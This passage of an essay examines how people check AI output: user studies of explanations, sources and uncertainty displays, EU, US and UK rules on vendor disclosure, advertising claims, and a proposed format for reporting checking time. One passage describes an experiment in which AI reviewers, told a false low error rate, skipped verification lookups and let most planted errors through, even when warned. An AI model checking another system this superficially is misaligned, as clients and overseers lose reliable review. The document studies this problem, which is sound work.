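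Whether sources alone beat an explanation alone depends on how bad each kind of error is. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, participants would accept 83 of the wrong ones with explanations and 68 with sources. But they would also reject 239 of the 900 right answers with sources, compared with 196 with explanations. Sources alone are the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is surely true of a court filing, but perhaps not of a first list of ideas.

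According to the logs, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants spent 2.1 minutes on questions where they opened a source and 1.1 minutes on the others. When Theta was wrong, they answered 37% of questions correctly if they had opened a source and 24% if they hadn't, though this may be because careful people are more likely to click. A log of clicks would count every opened source as a check, but participants who had opened one still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate.

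Readers could spot some errors without checking a source. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave its population as around 213 million and South America's as around 430 million, which is about half, not two-thirds. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions helped, but most people still missed or ignored them. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will lose one of the few signs of an error that they can find in the text itself.

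*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations from an AI made people agree with it more often, whether or not it was right.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the ordinary job of checking a document. AI had extracted facts, such as a study's location or main finding, from three news articles about endangered animals, and participants judged whether each fact was correct. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had asked the AI model for plausible false versions and edited them to look like the correct ones. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted fact, and a third had an AI-written justification of the fact.

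Both aids made participants faster than reading the full article did. Those with the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the article, but those with the AI explanation accepted more wrong facts. A manager who only timed the checkers would have missed this difference and approved both aids. There was also preliminary evidence that participants over-relied on the explanation more when the fact was more complex.

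Tools for checking AI agents can have the same drawback. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people judged whether an agent's output was correct, some of them using a new interface designed to help. Those with the interface found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their judgments were not much more accurate overall, and they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident when they wrongly accepted an output.

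### Confidence displays and outside checks

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) comes nearest to directly testing whether stated confidence changes checking. Its 192 participants lived in the United States, most had degrees, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, four of which were wrong. Before deciding, they could open links in the AI's answer or search the web in a panel beside it. The software logged the links they opened, their searches and the time they took.

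The researchers split participants into four groups of 48. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw a bar showing the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the reasoning with an uncertainty score for each argument. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading where the model had been less sure of its choice.

| Display | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Links and searches |
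|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | Opened links for 55.7% of answers, searched for 34.2% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | No clear change |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | Opened links for 31.8%, searched for 24.7% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | No clear change |

Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and participants didn't check any more or less. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words were safe. Some participants used the shading as a guide to what to verify, while others found it distracting.

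The diagram reduced checking by a lot, and the researchers worry that people treated the AI's account of its own uncertainty as a substitute for outside sources. But their results also allow a more favorable interpretation. Participants with the diagram searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and only 15.7% of the right ones. Those without any display searched about equally often for both, at an average of 34.2%. The diagram may therefore have mainly reduced searches on right answers, which would explain why participants accepted no more wrong answers with it than without it. This depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. The researchers chose not to correct the confidence scores, since today's systems don't either. If the AI were confident in a wrong answer, the diagram would steer people away from a check they needed.

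The time per question didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants with the diagram may have studied it in the time they saved on links and searches. Timing alone would therefore have missed the drop of more than two-fifths in the share of answers for which people opened a link.

Checking also did little to protect these participants, who accepted about half the wrong answers in every group. One reported carefully verifying the answers through web searches and feeling very confident, but got 50% right, the same as guessing. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and more checking catches more errors only if the checker understands the sources well enough to recognise them.

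### Lijo's reviewer with the wrong error rate

In most of these experiments, the researchers don't know what error rate participants had in mind. Lijo could set it directly by using AI reviewers. The reviewers checked the kind of one-page financial brief described earlier, with nine figures, and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Their instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600).

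Lijo gave reviewers the same 40 drafts but told them different error rates. Twelve of the drafts (30%) had one wrong figure. Reviewers who were told the true rate made all nine lookups for each draft and let no errors through. Reviewers who were told 3% made about seven fewer lookups on average, and made none at all in 29 of the 40 reviews. They missed nine of the 12 errors, which left a wrong figure in 22.5% of their briefs.

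Under the time values in the instructions, the false error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in escaped errors. The reviewers' decisions made sense given what they believed, because at a 3% error rate skipping the check loses an expected 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes that checking takes.

The experiment also separates two ways over-trust could cause harm. People might check less, or they might see an error and still accept the AI's figure. Here, errors escaped only because reviewers checked less, since they corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it.

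Warning reviewers hardly helped. Lijo told another group of reviewers to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, they called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing, and errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which warning reviewers about misleading background information also failed, but removing the information restored their ability to find faults.

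Lijo says that the experiment shows nothing directly about people. The reviewers were copies of a single model with the costs written into their instructions, and they often wrote out the arithmetic before skipping a check. An office worker isn't given these costs and usually has no error rate either, only an impression from the wording. People also get tired, and they don't reliably correct what they see. The participants who opened Theta's sources still accepted most of its wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence about companies that use one AI system to check another. For people, it shows only that the pattern in Lijo's model, in which over-trust makes work faster and worse, can occur when a checker follows the costs exactly.

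### Do the remedies point to the errors?

A useful warning directs people to the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and marks 200 as uncertain. If 70 of the errors are among the marked answers, someone who checks only those checks a fifth of the answers and can find 70 of the 100 errors. If the system had marked 200 answers at random, checking them would find only about 20. A notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes doesn't help people choose which answers to check, so they can only check more of everything or ignore the notice.

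Calibrated confidence would therefore be valuable, and Zhou and colleagues' participants used expressions of confidence and doubt well when they matched the facts. But in that game every confident answer was right and every doubtful one was wrong, which no real system achieves. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends first-person expressions of doubt, and warns that remedies for over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's users.

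The 30 errors in the unmarked answers may be the hardest to catch. Some systems estimate uncertainty by generating an answer several times and comparing the versions. *SpanUQ* (2026) notes that this estimate is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, so the method fails on the errors the model is most confident about. *SpanUQ* marks individual passages instead of whole answers, so that people can check specific claims. It warns that readers may assume somebody has verified the unmarked passages.

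In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether marking a text can direct where readers use a fixed number of checks. Eighteen students each reviewed two long AI-written texts and could make exactly five checks on each. One text had a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. For the other, the students used U-Lens, which ranks the doubtful passages and explains what might be wrong with each.

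Students used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error when they had the labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. The task took them 28.8 minutes with the labels and 22.3 minutes with U-Lens. They judged 62.5% of the checked passages correctly with the labels and 72.5% with U-Lens, but this difference could be due to chance.

The labels had also given students a measure of uncertainty, but students still had to work out which sentence to start with and what was wrong with it. That suggests that naming a specific doubt matters more than showing a score. The drawback is that marking some sentences can affect how people check the rest. One student said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time searching the unmarked parts for anything the system had missed. Mei and colleagues didn't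 compare how many errors remained in each finished text, so it's unclear whether the better-aimed checks left fewer errors.

A link to a 40-page report adds reading, while a link to the right paragraph shows people where to look. This probably explains why the three paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment saved time without harming accuracy. It also fits the large time saving with Scout, which linked each claim about a patient to a passage in the record. But Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who worked from excerpts missed more key information than those who searched the full text, so linked passages do little to help people notice omissions.

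Another approach is to slow people down, for example by hiding the AI's answer until they have given their own. Researchers call these interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, notes that they encourage reflection without showing people where the AI went wrong. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, they reduce reliance on wrong answers without improving people's ability to rely on the right ones. They may suit decisions where a wrong answer would do serious harm, but they mostly add safety by making people do more work.

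### Online participants and professionals

None of the experiments on doubtful phrases or confidence displays tested people whose job depended on the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded medical workers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues paid every participant $3.75, whatever they answered. Professionals have more to lose and usually know the subject, so they depend less on the wording.

The rates of checking in these experiments probably don't carry over to offices, since they vary a lot even between studies. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources more often than the online participants (63.8% against 25.8%). The researcher's presence may have made them more careful, as it might in any workplace study with observers. Errors were also unusually common in the experiments, at 30% to 50% of answers. At work they may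 be much rarer, and so easier to miss.

The direction of the effects is more likely to hold, because some evidence from professionals agrees with it. *VArify* cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) over-trusted wrong AI answers with helpful-looking diagrams. The physicians who answered simulated patient messages using fluent drafts left in errors they could have recognised, and most considered the drafts safe. Professional translators corrected more serious errors when software marked doubtful passages, but they didn't work faster. Marking may therefore improve experts' work without saving them time, whereas the students with U-Lens saved time without a clear gain in accuracy.

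Expertise can also make checking less effective. Hugie and colleagues cite research in which participants gave more weight to wrong AI estimates when the estimates matched their own initial mistakes. An experienced lawyer who expects a certain ruling might more readily accept an invented case that supports it than a student with no expectation would. No experiment described here tested this. A test would require planting errors in realistic legal work, varying the wording, and recording which sources the lawyers opened and which errors they left in.

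## What procurement rules and laws ask of vendors

An employer who can't tell from an answer's wording how much checking it needs might ask the vendor, but vendors mostly don't have to answer. The European Union's AI Act, the US government's purchasing rules, and US rules on health software do not require vendors to state how long people need to check their systems' output.

Many of these rules require human oversight, but that is different from requiring vendors to report how much work checking takes. Suppose an employer buys an AI system that ranks job applicants. A law can require the vendor to make checking possible by designing the system so that a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking. To report the work involved, the vendor would also have to tell the employer, for example, that recruiters need about four minutes per application and overrule one ranking in ten.

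### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its most detailed duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select applicants or banks use to score borrowers. The company that develops such a system, which the Act calls the provider, must supply instructions for use to the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Article 13 requires these instructions to state the system's level of accuracy, give information that helps deployers interpret the output, and describe the measures for human oversight.

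The list in *Article 13* also covers resources, but only "the computational and hardware resources needed", not staff time. It then covers the system's expected lifetime and any necessary maintenance, including its frequency. A buyer could argue that regularly checking the output counts as maintenance, but that seems a stretch, because the clause is about keeping the system working properly and human oversight has its own item in the list.

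A provider could therefore comply by writing that a trained recruiter should review every rejected application. An employer who expects 2,000 rejections a year would not learn from this whether each review takes one minute or ten, and so whether to plan for 33 or 333 hours of review a year.

The provider may know more than it has to tell the employer. Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to assess the necessary oversight measures in the system's technical documentation. Regulators can ask for that documentation, but the Act gives customers no right to see it.

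Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the Act's term for relying too much on a machine's output. A provider could satisfy this with a warning on the screen and some training material, although warnings did little for the AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often users accept wrong output.

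Article 14 sets a minimum number of checkers in one case. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article sets no minimum time for these checks.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Woods worried in 1985 that users of machine advice had responsibility without real authority, and the article at least makes authority a legal requirement. The law sets no minimum staffing and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. A regulator might decide that a recruiter with thirty seconds per application lacks the "necessary support", but nobody has tested that reading.

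Public bodies and some companies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists what the assessment covers, including how often the organisation intends to use the system and which oversight measures it will take. The assessment doesn't have to include the time each check takes, which could be combined with the frequency of use to estimate the total time spent checking.

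A stricter Article 13 would still not cover most of the tools described so far. Coding agents, drafting assistants for financial analysts and research tools for private law firms are generally not high-risk under the Act, so their vendors do not have to provide such instructions.

### New dates for the European rules

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the applicant-ranking tool (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into other products (Leaseurope, *New application dates*).

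Part of the reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act does not specify how a provider should describe oversight measures, so one of those standards could recommend including the expected time per review.

Providers of systems that generate text must already mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, though AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. If the office's software displays these marks, they could show a colleague who receives a report that AI wrote it, but not whether the sender had checked it.

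### How the US government buys AI

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. According to the National Law Review, it makes agencies responsible for training staff and providing safeguards for human intervention when they use *high-impact* AI, meaning AI that serves as the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The agency therefore has to provide the oversight, however much staff time it takes.

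The other memorandum, M-25-22, is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It covers purchases that agencies have put out to tender since 30 September 2025. It doesn't tell agencies to ask how long checking takes, but it gives them several ways to find out:

- Agencies must test the systems vendors offer, as far as practicable, before choosing one.
- Contracts must let agencies evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and vendors must give them the access and time to do so.
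- For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble what the system handles in daily use, and the vendor should not have access to them.
- Agencies should periodically evaluate what the system is worth, considering its efficiency, its risks and its running costs.

An agency could time its staff in each of these evaluations and count their hours as a running cost. But it could also follow every step while measuring only accuracy, without learning how long its staff spend checking AI output.

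OMB also encourages agencies to pay vendors partly by results, but agencies must first consider whether their metrics can "adequately measure baseline performance". For checking time, the baseline is how long the work takes without AI. METR found this hard to measure once developers refused to work without AI, so an agency should time the work before introducing the system.

The memorandum excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text, but covers software that people use mainly for its AI functions. Many office workers use AI through features added to software their employer already had, so some of their checking of AI output falls outside these purchasing rules.

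Another memorandum, from December 2025, covers the language models that agencies buy. It implements an executive order under which these models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That might help people choose what to check, if the models express doubt where they actually make errors. This requirement covers what the models write, not how long people spend checking it.

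### A label for health software, until 28 December

American health care has had something closer to a product label. Hospitals rely on federally certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of this software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they supply with it, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These tools include sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of readmission.

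The attributes listed in the regulation, *Decision support interventions* (2024), include who paid for the tool, what it is for, how its developer trained and tested it, how well it performs and how often the developer updates it. One describes the tool's role in decisions, such as whether it informs clinicians or replaces their management of the patient. None describes how long clinicians need to check the tool's output or how often they reject it.

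The label can also lack the information a buyer needs most. The software is allowed to show that no information is available on how the tool performed on outside data, whether it improved patients' outcomes, or how valid it is on the hospital's own data. But the software must let a hospital add its own attributes, so the hospital could record the average review time for an alert next to the vendor's accuracy figures, where its purchasing staff would see both.

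The same regulation requires software to export a log of conventional alerts, which are based on published guidelines. The log records the user, the date, the location and what the user did with each alert. A hospital can use it to count how often clinicians overrode an alert, but not to measure how long they spent checking it.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification programme, has now withdrawn the label, usually called a "model card", through a new rule, HTI-5 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Developers will also no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

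ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14. The final rule still removes the label, although a large majority of the public comments opposed its removal, according to Nonalgorithmic.

ONC mainly argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients. It also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC expects that developers with fewer requirements to meet will have more time to support hospitals and doctors.

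Some commenters replied that the label's real readers are the committees that choose and monitor a hospital's software. This is a good reply, because a committee may need the facts only once, before it buys, and no one should expect a doctor on a night shift to read them. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about cost, and neither side seems to have much evidence on how committees used the cards. A hospital that wants the 31 facts after 28 December will have to ask for them in its contract, where it could also ask for review times.

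### Questionnaires from states and cities

State and local governments often ask vendors to fill in a form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public bodies that share documents for buying AI, publishes the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, and Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* uses the same questions. The coalition asks which performance metrics the vendor uses, how well the system currently does on them, and how users can monitor performance once the system is running. A vendor can answer all three questions without mentioning staff time.

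Vendors tend to answer in technical terms. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024) notes that many rely on metrics such as accuracy or ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much of its wording matches one written by a person. An error as small as the translator's missing "not" would barely change a ROUGE score, even if an official needed a long time to find it.

The GovAI Coalition also has a template of standards for contracts, and its slides list requirements on review, performance, bias and human oversight for contractors who operate AI systems. Under such contracts, the contractor's employees may check the output. The city then pays for the checking as part of the contract price and doesn't see it as a separate item.

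The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics is mostly a checklist. Officials tick whether the vendor has provided its performance metrics and results, and whether these are adequate for the state's use. An official could mark a vendor's documents as inadequate because they leave out review time, but would have to think of this themselves.

It is uncertain how much these forms influence purchases. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, a qualitative study of the GovAI FactSheet, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that there is little evidence on how vendors produce such documents or how officials interpret and use them. Vendors write the answers themselves and have a reason to choose flattering metrics.

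### British public bodies

NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes also expects clinicians to review the output before they rely on it. It warns NHS organisations that they may be liable for errors and advises them to address this risk in their contracts with suppliers.

Government departments also have to publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template has fields for how often staff use the tool and how people review its output. If a department gave the review time per use in minutes, readers could work out the total time spent on review, but departments can describe the review process instead. They may need the vendor's help to complete the record.

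### Putting checking time in a contract

A buyer can ask a vendor for more than the law requires, but vendors' standard terms usually make users responsible for checking output. For example, OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review as appropriate, before they use or share it. The terms don't specify how much review is appropriate.

Acceptance tests, which a product must pass before the buyer pays for it, often measure only accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a city's benefits office wants AI to summarise case files, which takes a caseworker 40 minutes per file by hand. Product B makes more mistakes than product A but links each statement to a page in the file. Caseworkers find every error, and each faulty summary takes ten minutes to repair.

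| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error | 5% | 8% |
| Checking time per summary | 20 min | 8 min |
| Repair time, averaged over all summaries | 0.5 min | 0.8 min |
| Human time per summary | 20.5 min | 8.8 min |

An office that considered only accuracy would choose A. If the office handles 1,000 files a month, A requires 195 more hours of work every month than B.

To find this out, the office could run a pilot in which it randomly assigns files to product A, product B or work by hand, and times the caseworkers. Somebody who doesn't know how each summary was made should then check the finished summaries for remaining errors. This audit has to be fairly large, because even if it finds no errors in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be almost 3% (with 95% confidence). To show that fewer than 1% contain an error, the office needs about 300 summaries without errors,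 which would take 100 hours to audit at 20 minutes each.

One pilot isn't enough, because checking time can change after the contract begins. Clinicians in the trial of Epic's summary tool used half as many summaries in the third month as in the first. The vendor may also release a new version. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and to return to the old version if the new one falls short. The benefits office could repeat its timing test before a new version is deployed. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep their own records of the alerts they override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes.

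Paying the vendor by results can make things worse if the contract measures only time. Suppose the office pays product B's vendor for each minute saved. A caseworker who glances at a summary for one minute and sends it on saves 7.8 more minutes than one who checks and repairs it. The vendor earns more, but 8% of the summaries go out with an error. By Lijo's break-even calculation, glancing saves time overall only if sorting out an error that gets through takes less than 98 minutes. A wrongly refused benefit would probably take longer. The payment should therefore also depend on the errors that an audit finds.

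A pilot run by Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, shows how payment can conflict with accuracy. In the pilot, called WISeR, companies use AI in six states to help decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment before the patient receives it, and they earn part of their pay from the savings on requests they deny. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians thus reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved (22 of every 38).

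In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an online portal that wasn't ready. The public learned of the demands because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. The figures show how often review changed the outcome, but not how many hours it took or whether the reviewers were always right. Even so, buyers have good reason to keep the review when a vendor benefits from denials.

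Liability for errors has a similar problem. Suppose the benefits office sends out 12,000 summaries a year, 1% of them contain an error, and each error takes ten hours to sort out. That is 1,200 hours, or $60,000 at $50 an hour. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at a year's fees, so a vendor that charges $40,000 a year would cover at most two-thirds of the loss. It would probably also argue that the caseworkers should have caught the errors, since the terms made them responsible for checking. To settle that argument, the contract would have to define a reasonable check, for example eight minutes by a trained caseworker with the file open. A vendor that accepted this definition would commit to a checking time.

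### Advertising claims about time saved

Vendors' claims about time saved also come under advertising law, whether or not a buyer has signed a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, and the commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. An objective claim such as "saves six hours a week" could mislead customers if the figure leaves out time spent checking the output, even when the vendor's survey is genuine. In Britain, the advertising industry's code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them.

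The closest case so far is a June 2025 review of Microsoft's advertising by the National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's own complaints system. Microsoft had claimed that 67% to 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive after several weeks. The division concluded that the underlying study showed only that users felt more productive, not that they were, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. The division is not a court and cannot fine anyone, but METR's first trial found a similar gap between belief and results, with developers believing AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Most of the vendor surveys described earlier also measure what users believe, though they would be easier to defend if they were advertised that way.

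The attorney general of Texas used consumer-protection law against an accuracy claim in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without a fine. The settlement requires it to disclose how it defines and calculates any such metrics it advertises, or to have an independent auditor support them.

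Definitions matter because a measured error rate depends on how strict the reviewer is, as it did in Fox and colleagues' tests of AI scribes. If vendors also had to define their claims of hours saved, they would have to disclose whether they counted the time spent checking output.

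## What a reportable figure would look like

The Texas settlement requires Pieces Technologies to explain how it calculates any error rate it advertises. A vendor that wanted to publish checking time with a similar explanation would have to invent the format, because no regulator, standards body or vendor appears to have published one. The closest proposals come from two independent researchers. Lijo wrote a checklist for any claim that AI saves time, and Ahuja's *The Checking Problem* (2026) proposes reporting the share of a system's output that a person has to inspect.

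### Lijo's checklist

Someone who claims that an AI tool saves time should, according to Lijo:

1. Say which average the claim uses, and which tasks and workers it covers.
2. Time people with and without the tool, instead of asking them to estimate.
3. Have auditors examine finished work from both groups without knowing which group it came from, and report the difference in defects with an interval.
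4. Report the break-even defect cost if the tool is faster but lets through more defects, or slower but lets through fewer.
5. Report checking time and repairs, if the trial recorded them.
6. Report the cost of running the AI separately, in money.
7. Allow for the fact that each worker does several of the tasks.
8. Choose any subgroups of tasks before seeing the results, or test them on fresh data.
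9. Back any claim that no review is needed with enough audits that find no defects.
10. Publish the analysis plan in advance and state how small an effect the trial could detect.

Lijo requires trials to report checking time only if they recorded it, because total time is enough to calculate time saved. A disclosure about verification labor, however, must include checking time.

Two valid ways of averaging the same trial can give different results. Suppose a tool lengthens a ten-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 60. Averaging the percentage changes (50% longer and 40% shorter) gives a 5% slowdown, while comparing total minutes (75 instead of 110) gives a 32% saving. Lijo recommends comparing total minutes because employers pay for hours. For METR's first trial, that method gives a slowdown of 24% instead of 19%.

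Choosing subgroups after seeing the results can make luck look like reliability. Suppose an AI system gets every task right 80% of the time. The vendor tries each task ten times and calls a task "reliable" if at least nine attempts succeed. About 38% of the tasks will qualify by chance, and the vendor will report a success rate of 93% for them. New attempts at the same tasks would succeed about 80% of the time.

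### From checklist to disclosure

The vendor first has to name the tasks. "Document work" is too broad, as Ahuja's tests of AI systems on financial documents show. The systems extracted fixed details from fund documents without error, but got only about 80% of answers right when reconciling an account balance with its transactions. The tasks should also be a random sample of real work. GDPval's tasks came with all the necessary context in the prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI systems did worse when given less context. A vendor that tests only well-specified requests will probably report less checking and repair than customers will need.

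The disclosure should then give the checkers' occupation and experience, how well they knew the material, and how long they had practised with the tool. An average for senior accountants working on familiar clients is weak evidence of how long trainees would take.

Researchers should randomly assign each task to be done with or without the tool, and time people as they work. Each person should do one task at a time, because start and end times mean little when someone runs several AI agents at once. To separate checking from repair, researchers can label screen recordings as METR did, but with a separate label for each. Running a test and reading a corrected version both count as checking. Recordings of tasks done without the tool need the same labels, because people also check and correct their own work.

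Next, auditors examine the finished work from both groups for anything its owner would send back. Hiding which group produced each piece can be hard. GDPval's graders saw unlabelled deliverables, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Putting all the work into the same template would help but wouldn't hide everything.

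Auditors also make mistakes. Lijo points out that if they miss the same share of defects in both groups, the difference between the groups looks smaller than it is but doesn't change direction. A wrong answer key can do more damage. One of Ahuja's keys put a client in the wrong regulatory category, which marked two AI models wrong for correct answers and made a third look perfect because it had made the same mistake. None of Ahuja's automatic checks caught this. A second auditor should therefore repeat a sample of the audits independently.

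Finally, every figure needs a confidence interval that reflects how many people took part as well as how many tasks they did, because one unusually careful worker can affect twenty results. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, 95% intervals that ignored this contained the true value only 88% of the time.

### A specimen for an invented product

SampleDraft 3.2 is a fictitious tool that drafts one-page financial briefs like the analyst's, and every number in this specimen is also fictitious. Six firms supplied assignments for 800 briefs they needed between April and June 2026. Forty analysts with one to five years' experience, who had practised with SampleDraft for two weeks, wrote 20 briefs each. Each analyst wrote ten of them, chosen at random, with SampleDraft and the other ten by hand. Two auditors compared all 800 finished briefs and the 400 unedited AI drafts with the filings. The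 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Per brief (invented figures) | With SampleDraft | By hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, prompting and waiting | 10 min (9 to 11) | 76 min (71 to 81) | −66 min (−71 to −61) |
| Checking | 24 min (21 to 27) | 8 min (6 to 10) | +16 min (+12 to +20) |
| Repair | 6 min (4 to 8) | 4 min (3 to 5) | +2 min (0 to +4) |
| All human time | 40 min (36 to 44) | 88 min (82 to 94) | −48 min (−54 to −42) |
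| AI drafts with a defect before checking | 30% (25 to 35) | none made | |
| Finished briefs with a defect | 6% (3.2 to 8.8) | 3% (1 to 5) | +3 points (−0.5 to +6.5) |

The vendor would also report that the middle half of the analysts averaged 16 to 31 minutes of checking per brief, and that the AI costs $2 per brief to run.

SampleDraft saves 48 minutes, or 55%, even though checking takes three times as long as it does for a brief written by hand. With a 3-point increase in defects, it saves time overall unless each extra defect takes more than 48 ÷ 0.03, or 1,600 minutes (about 27 hours), to correct. But the increase in defects is uncertain. If it were 6.5 points, the threshold would be about 12 hours, and if it were zero or less, there would be no trade-off. A firm that can correct a wrong brief in three hours has enough information to buy, but one whose clients trade on the figures might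 want a larger trial first.

The time saved would be misleading without the last row, because a vendor could increase it by encouraging analysts to skim the drafts. If they skimmed, checking might fall to 4 minutes and repair to 2, so that a brief took 16 minutes and the saving rose from 48 minutes to 72. If 25% of the finished briefs then contained a defect, there would be 19 more defective briefs in every hundred. The extra 24 minutes saved per brief would be worthwhile only if each defect took less than about two hours to sort out (24 ÷ 0.19 is 126 minutes).

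Reporting defects alone would be just as incomplete. People who spent two hours checking every brief might let almost no defects through, but they would be slower than people without the tool.

### Claims that nobody needs to check

Some vendors may want to say that customers can skip the review altogether. Lijo's rule says how much evidence that takes. If a system's true error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* audited drafts all turn out clean is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some tolerable level, that chance has to be 5% or less at that level. This works out at roughly:

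k = 3 ÷ tolerable error rate

The vendor would need 352 clean audits at a tolerable rate of 0.85%, the threshold in Lijo's main example, and about 3,000 at 0.1%.

The 352 audits support the 0.85% claim only if all of them are clean. If the auditors found one defect, the vendor would need about 560 audits. The audits must also cover the kind of task the claim is about, and the auditors must catch the defects. If they caught only half, 352 clean audits would show only that the error rate was below about 1.7%. Drafts about the same documents are not fully independent evidence. Lijo calls it generous to treat the 140 clean briefs in the AI experiment as independent, because they came from only 20 sets of filings.

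Buyers tolerate different error rates, so whether "no review needed" is true depends on the buyer's stakes as well as the product. A vendor should therefore publish the number of audits and the number of defects, so that each buyer can calculate the defect rate and decide whether it is low enough.

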